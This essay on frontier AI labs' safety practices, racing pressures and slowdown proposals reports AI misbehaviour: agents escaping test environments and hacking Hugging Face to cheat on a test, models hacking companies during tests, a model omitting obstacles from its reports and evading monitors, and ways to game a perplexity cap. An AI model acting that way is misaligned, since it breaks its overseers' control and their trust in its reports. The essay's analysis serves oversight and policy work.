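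OpenAI's reports on its recent models are much fuller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages before the company's assessment of catastrophic risks. About 27 of those pages cover whether people can monitor the model, including whether it can hide its reasoning when it tries to. The card also describes tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on the day it released the model.

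OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose results that reflect badly on them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the newer model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that jailbreaks had become more effective, and adjusted both new models' refusals in response. Most other alignment scores were about the same, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He praises the company for reporting the results plainly, but sees no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

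Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during hacking tests.

These two companies' reports have become more complete, but the assurance in them has weakened. A lab that had stopped looking for problems would have produced a shorter, more positive report. But a long list of faults doesn't show that anyone had time to fix them, and readers cannot tell what the company left out.

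### Models that only the lab uses

System cards mostly describe the version that customers receive. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argues that labs run earlier versions without the same tests or safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, connects Chan's warning to two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during separate tests.

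OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. A lab has good reason to remove a model's refusals when testing how well it can hack, because the lab can't measure an ability the model refuses to use. But monitoring the model and isolating the computers it runs on would not have spoiled the measurement.

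These incidents are the clearest evidence that safety work inside the labs was inadequate, but they do not show that it had been better earlier. Older models could not have carried out such attacks, so weak isolation did much less harm. Precautions can become insufficient simply because the model has improved.

### How competition enters written commitments

Under some companies' safety frameworks, the decision to hold a model back now depends partly on what competitors do. In 2024 OpenAI said it would not release a model above "Medium" risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to that level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which it published in April 2025, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

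OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards can achieve less when a dangerous system is already on the market. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Fortune that the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

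OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a rival's unprotected model will help anyone build a weapon, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm. With accidents, each lab adds its own risk to the total. If two labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of disastrously losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent. If one lab cuts its own chance to 2 percent, the total falls to about 12 percent, even if the other lab changes nothing.

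Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, Billy Perrigo reported in Time. It dropped the core of its framework, a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Perrigo that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

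The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It replaced the pledge with promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to be at least as careful as its competitors. Kaplan denied that this was a U-turn. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the openness but thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

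Both readings have some merit. In Gan's scenario, restraint by one of three labs reduces the probability of disaster about a quarter as much as a common rule does. That contradicts the idea that stopping alone would help nobody, but supports Anthropic's view that most of the benefit depends on others. The new condition, like the clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a rival, has little force when several labs are close together, because each can honestly doubt that it is the leader.

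The two companies' explanations are the best evidence that competition changes what labs promise, but they are weaker evidence of how it affects labs' behavior, since Anthropic had never announced a halt to training under the old pledge.

### Resignations and staff reports

Staff see tests, deadlines and arguments that never appear in a system card. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, left OpenAI and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Two more resignations drew wide attention in autumn 2026.

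Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

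Robinson's judgement is important because he knew both what the company had found and what it published. But neither his description of the culture nor Coxon's warning includes a figure that could be compared with an earlier year. People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative of their colleagues, since satisfied employees stay and dissatisfied ones who need the salary may say nothing.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the broadest account, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were,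 and researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that one aggrieved person invented the story. But the sources are anonymous, Mills does not say how many work at each company, and the two companies have thousands of employees. Many of the sources also feared a future decision. When the article was published, the companies had not released the models these sources were worried about.

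OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson thus accepted part of the critics' case, since the summer's hacking incidents all involved models that the public could not use.

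### Models held back from release

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that labs do not always put speed first. In April 2026 the company judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it offered the model only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to customers in general.

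In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". It therefore set the safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic thus saved time by making the product less useful, whereas the race models assume that a lab can save time only by accepting more danger.

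Anthropic lost some sales by restricting the model, but its overall loss may have been smaller than it seems. Selected customers could still use the model, the announcement advertised its strength, and a lab short of chips cannot serve everyone anyway. The restriction is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would delay a release, but not that it would do so however much it stood to lose.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in its framework. The company released the model in September but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. By the end of September, OpenAI had also paused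 training twice in three months after its agents escaped from test environments.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outside testers used to depend heavily on the company they were testing. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its summary, but readers could not know what it would have published without needing approval.

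Outside evaluators got better terms in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can demand narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors also publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

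AI labs invite their outside assessors and can presumably stop inviting them. Unlike bank examiners, these assessors have no legal powers, and none of them can block a release. But they can see how a lab uses its unreleased models, which is not visible to a tester who receives a nearly finished product three weeks before launch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now publishes risk reports in place of its old pledge. In one, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an outside group, published a review of that claim on 20 October.

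METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also shown METR examples withheld from the public version, which led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

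The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating because it affects whether a stronger model with the same safeguards would also be safe. It might be if good safeguards kept the risk low. But if the risk was low because the model's capability was limited, every new model weakens the case, and the company needs better safeguards to keep the risk low. The withheld examples also suggest that readers of public reports may think too highly of a lab's precautions, although one review of one company cannot show how common this is.

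METR assessed Anthropic's safety work at one point in time. It did not compare that work with the previous year's or measure how much of any weakness was due to competitors.

### Whether safety work shrank or fell behind, and why

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI sharply cut the time it allowed for some important tests. The evidence that safety work as a whole shrank is much weaker. In 2026 OpenAI was monitoring far more AI activity and publishing longer reports than it had two years earlier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also letting in outside assessors and restricting dangerous models. Some areas of safety work may still have lost staff, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

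The evidence that safety work has fallen behind capabilities is considerably better, and much of it comes from the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has warned that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways of checking for misbehaviour, is becoming less effective as models advance (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting its chief executive, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Both companies benefit from emphasising how powerful their models are, but METR and SecureBio independently found specific weaknesses. This evidence concerns how well safety methods work and does not establish that labs spend a smaller share of their money or chips on safety. A lab that doubled that share might still not know how to control a model that can deceive its monitors.

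Competition probably shortened some of the tests. People involved in the 2025 tests told reporters that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024, which helps explain why the launch date was so hard to move. But automated tests and reusable methods would have saved time anyway, and nobody can say how many weeks of testing were lost to each cause.

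Expert opinion cannot settle the question either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The survey shows that many experts believe competition is dangerous, but it did not measure how the labs behave.

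These companies have sometimes held models back despite facing the same competitors. Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed that of Astra, because of the danger of hacking. Testers can demonstrate that danger, customers and officials understand it, and victims could trace the harm to the company. In another case, OpenAI stopped training only after agents had escaped their test environments. A lab under competitive pressure may be most willing to wait when it can already prove the danger, which gives the least protection against hazards that nobody yet knows how to test for.

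## Agreements and rules meant to slow the race

A lab that pauses before it can prove there is a danger may fall behind rivals that continue. In autumn 2026, executives, scientists and governments therefore discussed how labs could slow down together, or at least watch one another more closely. Their proposals address different causes of racing: the prize for being first, the shared hazard, mistrust between competitors, and the number of labs.

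| Proposal | What it limits | Who would check | Cost of a breach | Cause of racing it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each lab (Amodei) | Nothing directly | Independent evaluators | Bad publicity | Mistrust |
| Common limits for labs in democracies (Amodei) | Rate of progress | Labs and governments would have to decide | Depends on the agreement or law | Prize and shared hazard |
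| White House accord | Nothing; companies promise controls and audits | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | No penalty | Shared hazard, through better safety work |
| Perplexity cap (Altman and Brockman) | Level of capability | Labs would have to decide | Depends on the agreement | Prize and shared hazard |
| Mergers | Number of labs | Competition authorities and courts | Authorities can block the merger | Number of labs |
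| Talks between the United States and China | Nothing so far | Nobody so far | None so far | Mistrust |

### Amodei's essay and the open letter

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, divides the plan into three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

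A lab can take the first step, giving an evaluator a desk and a company laptop, without waiting for its rivals, because doing so hardly slows it down. Anthropic committed to this at once. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Both companies had announced such arrangements by mid-November. Evaluators can reduce mistrust if rivals believe their reports, but they don't reduce the advantage of being first.

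The second step works only if all the leading labs take it. Amodei wants the governments of the United States and other democracies to help the companies coordinate. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

Gan's model offers a rough test of that argument. The table shows what happens in his three-lab scenario when labs use a smaller share of their compute for capability research. His formula gives the length of the period.

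| Research share | Length of the period if all three labs adopt it | Probability of disaster if all three adopt it | Probability if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 75% | – |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% | – |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% | 65% |

Halving research delays the end of the period by only four months, partly because the labs keep adding chips, and reduces the risk by only nine points. In this scenario, a large gain in safety takes a year or more of delay. Amodei's argument would be stronger if safety research advanced faster than Gan assumes.

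The last column shows why a common rule is so important. A lab that cuts its research alone reduces risk by less than a third as much as all three labs would by making the same cut. In this model, a voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Hassabis soon joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the tools that a slowdown would require, but didn't propose a particular speed. The request is modest but sensible, because enforcing a limit requires a way to measure what is being limited.

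### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six companies run frontier labs, and Nvidia mainly sells them chips. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats
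- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The text fits on one page. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, although it leaves room for governments to turn the four layers into law later. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

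Two months later, the six companies agreed on deadlines with the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each must form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These commitments are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. When it began work in October, the task force had also told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

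A company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Executives can also ignore an internal team. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, staff had seen the problem but lacked the power to act on it, so another internal team would help only if executives had to listen to it. The board committee could make them listen, provided its members are willing to delay a product.

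Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab could still choose how much of its compute goes to research and would gain as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, labs would respond by raising research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, and the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if they kept their research share unchanged.

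The same model also gives some support to the accord's defenders. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent still cuts the probability of disaster by 21 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from halving research under a common rule. The signatories have promised far less than a fivefold increase in safety research, so this result shows only what stronger commitments of this kind could achieve. Combining that much safety work with a common rule on speed would lower the probability to about 4 percent.

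Audits could also help prepare for a limit on speed. An auditor who examined unreleased models could shorten the lag that, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, makes pacing harder to sustain. But Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. A report that only the company's board reads may improve that company's safety work, but it gives a rival no reason to slow down. The accord would be a better first step if auditors also told the government, or other auditors' clients, whether a lab was speeding up.

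### A cap on perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move that limit as they learn more, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

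The suggested yardstick is perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki favours. An inspector with access to a model can measure it quickly, the result is a single number, and no one has to judge whether an answer is good. Labs would have to agree on the test text and on a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently.

A cap limits the level of AI capability, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast it increases. A cap could reduce the advantage of being first, since a leader that reached it would have to wait while others caught up. The labs might then compete to be the first to show adequate safeguards, which would be a much better race, but they might also compete to persuade whoever judged the safeguards.

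Choosing the level of the cap would be difficult. OpenAI's log-perplexity has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year, so a cap set 0.1 below that of its best model would start to constrain the company in about eight months. At the slower rate OpenAI recorded before 2026, that would take four and a half years. Forecasters who expect different rates of progress could therefore disagree about whether a cap is strict or meaningless.

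Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A cap gives a lab an unusual reason to score badly. The lab could stop pre-training early and use the freed chips for later training, or train a model to predict the test text poorly while leaving its other abilities intact.

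OpenAI's models support Kaplan's first objection. GPT-4o was the base for o1 and o3, which were far better at mathematics and programming, so a cap on the base model's perplexity would have allowed all three. Pachocki would presumably answer that later training can only draw out intelligence that prediction has already produced. The disagreement therefore depends on how much ability labs can still extract from a fixed base. Nobody has measured that limit, but the gains from o1 onwards suggest that it is high. Perplexity might still be useful alongside total compute and tests of dangerous abilities, because a lab would find it harder to disguise all three at once.

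### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead identifies four concerns about cooperation between labs: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market and exchanging commercially sensitive information. He also lists useful forms of cooperation, including testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. Of these, an agreement to pause development at a danger threshold raises the hardest legal problem, because a pause limits output.

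Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this more lenient test to qualifying research ventures and to work on technical standards. He suggests separating agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output. Customers might gain at first. In his scenario, a lab that halves the share of its compute used for research can raise the share serving customers from 45 to 70 percent, which would make existing models cheaper or faster. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan does not claim that they would gain overall.

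Antitrust law may leave little room for safety arguments. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court could treat an agreement between AI labs differently because an AI catastrophe could kill people who never bought the product, but a lab's lawyers couldn't count on that.

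On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak on the public evidence, because executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. In the two months after the lawsuit, Google released four Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released new flagship models, so subscribers would struggle to show that they had lost anything.

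The suit could still discourage cooperation, because private plaintiffs who win federal antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. A company that breaks the White House accord faces no penalty, so a lab currently risks more by keeping an agreement to slow down than by breaking a promise about safety.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the labs hold safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both positions make sense, because a lab can test its models and give evaluators access without consulting its competitors, but it can't lawfully agree with them to limit the pace of development without government permission. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also considers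 new guidance. The two federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, which left labs with less guidance.

Guidance would harm competition less than an exemption, since officials could approve joint safety tests and still prosecute a deal on prices. But it would not protect labs from private lawsuits. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of those two agencies, is among the leaders of the White House task force. The companies may therefore expect his agency to tolerate their meetings on safety standards, but he can't promise that subscribers, state governments or foreign authorities will do the same.

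A statute would avoid most of this trouble. Labs that obey a limit Congress sets on the pace of AI development would not be conspiring with one another, and they may generally lobby for such a law together. A statute could also carry penalties and bind a lab that refused to join, which no private agreement can do.

### Fewer firms and protected incumbents

Two or three labs could agree on a pace of development and monitor one another more easily than ten could. Having so few labs also increases the risk to customers, because firms that meet to discuss pace can also discuss prices. Competition authorities have spent decades trying to prevent this kind of concentration and coordination.

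Mergers would face the same obstacle. If authorities measured the market by the computing power of the five best-documented frontier labs, its concentration index would be about 2,200. A merger between the two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, would add about 330 points (2 × 16.3 × 10.0). Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market above 1,800, so the presumption would apply to any merger among the five. The companies could try to rebut it, but arguing that the merger would slow progress would probably count against them.

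Rules can also protect the leading firms without any merger. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly preserve incumbents and their profits. Audit costs could have this effect. If a full audit cost $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but about 10% of what MiniMax was spending on computing power for research and training in 2025. Exempting labs below a certain size would ease the problem but leave some capable models unchecked.

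A limit on how fast labs may advance prolongs the leader's advantage. If every lab may advance only half as fast, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader can charge for its superior model for longer. A cap on capability has the opposite effect, because the follower reaches the cap six months after the leader and then sells an equally strong model. Critics who fear entrenched firms therefore have more reason to object to Amodei's rate limit than to OpenAI's cap, and a leading lab might be more willing to sign a rate limit.

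The critics are right that executives gain from some of the rules they recommend, but a rule that protects the companies it covers could also remove a real danger. The executives' gain is still a reason for governments to write the rules themselves and to let new firms enter on the same terms.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A law or agreement in the United States does not bind Chinese labs, and supporters of racing cite this as a reason not to slow down. According to an ABC News summary, Amodei proposed three levels of international agreement. He thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest. He compared such limits to Cold War treaties that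 capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

The two governments have not yet reached even the first level. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These could reduce mistrust by helping each side recognise when an incident was an accident, but they place no limits on either country.

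Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said there was agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

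Neither government can hold the other to a sentence that only one side has reported. The phrase in China's account is also too general to break, because a government could claim human control over almost any system it could switch off. A spoken understanding can still be useful, and the leaders may have wanted to leave the wording to officials.

Each of Amodei's levels would be harder to verify than the last. Either country can already test whether the other's public models help with biological weapons, much as CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for other dangers. Testing before release would require access to models that companies treat as trade secrets and governments may treat as military secrets. A speed limit would require inspectors to know what labs do with models they never release.

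Limits on AI development would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing and a way to check that nobody had altered them. They would also need to track computing power across borders, since Chinese labs rent chips abroad.

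A training run that needs less computing can be done at a smaller site, which is easier to hide. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours to train. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips would need nearly three years for the same run, and one with 100,000 would need more than three months, so inspectors who found every site of that size could detect such a project in time. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth as much training compute and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index. The 10,000-chip site could train it in about nine days. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would therefore constrain the labs that use the most chips, most of them American, and could miss the efficient developers that American officials worry about.
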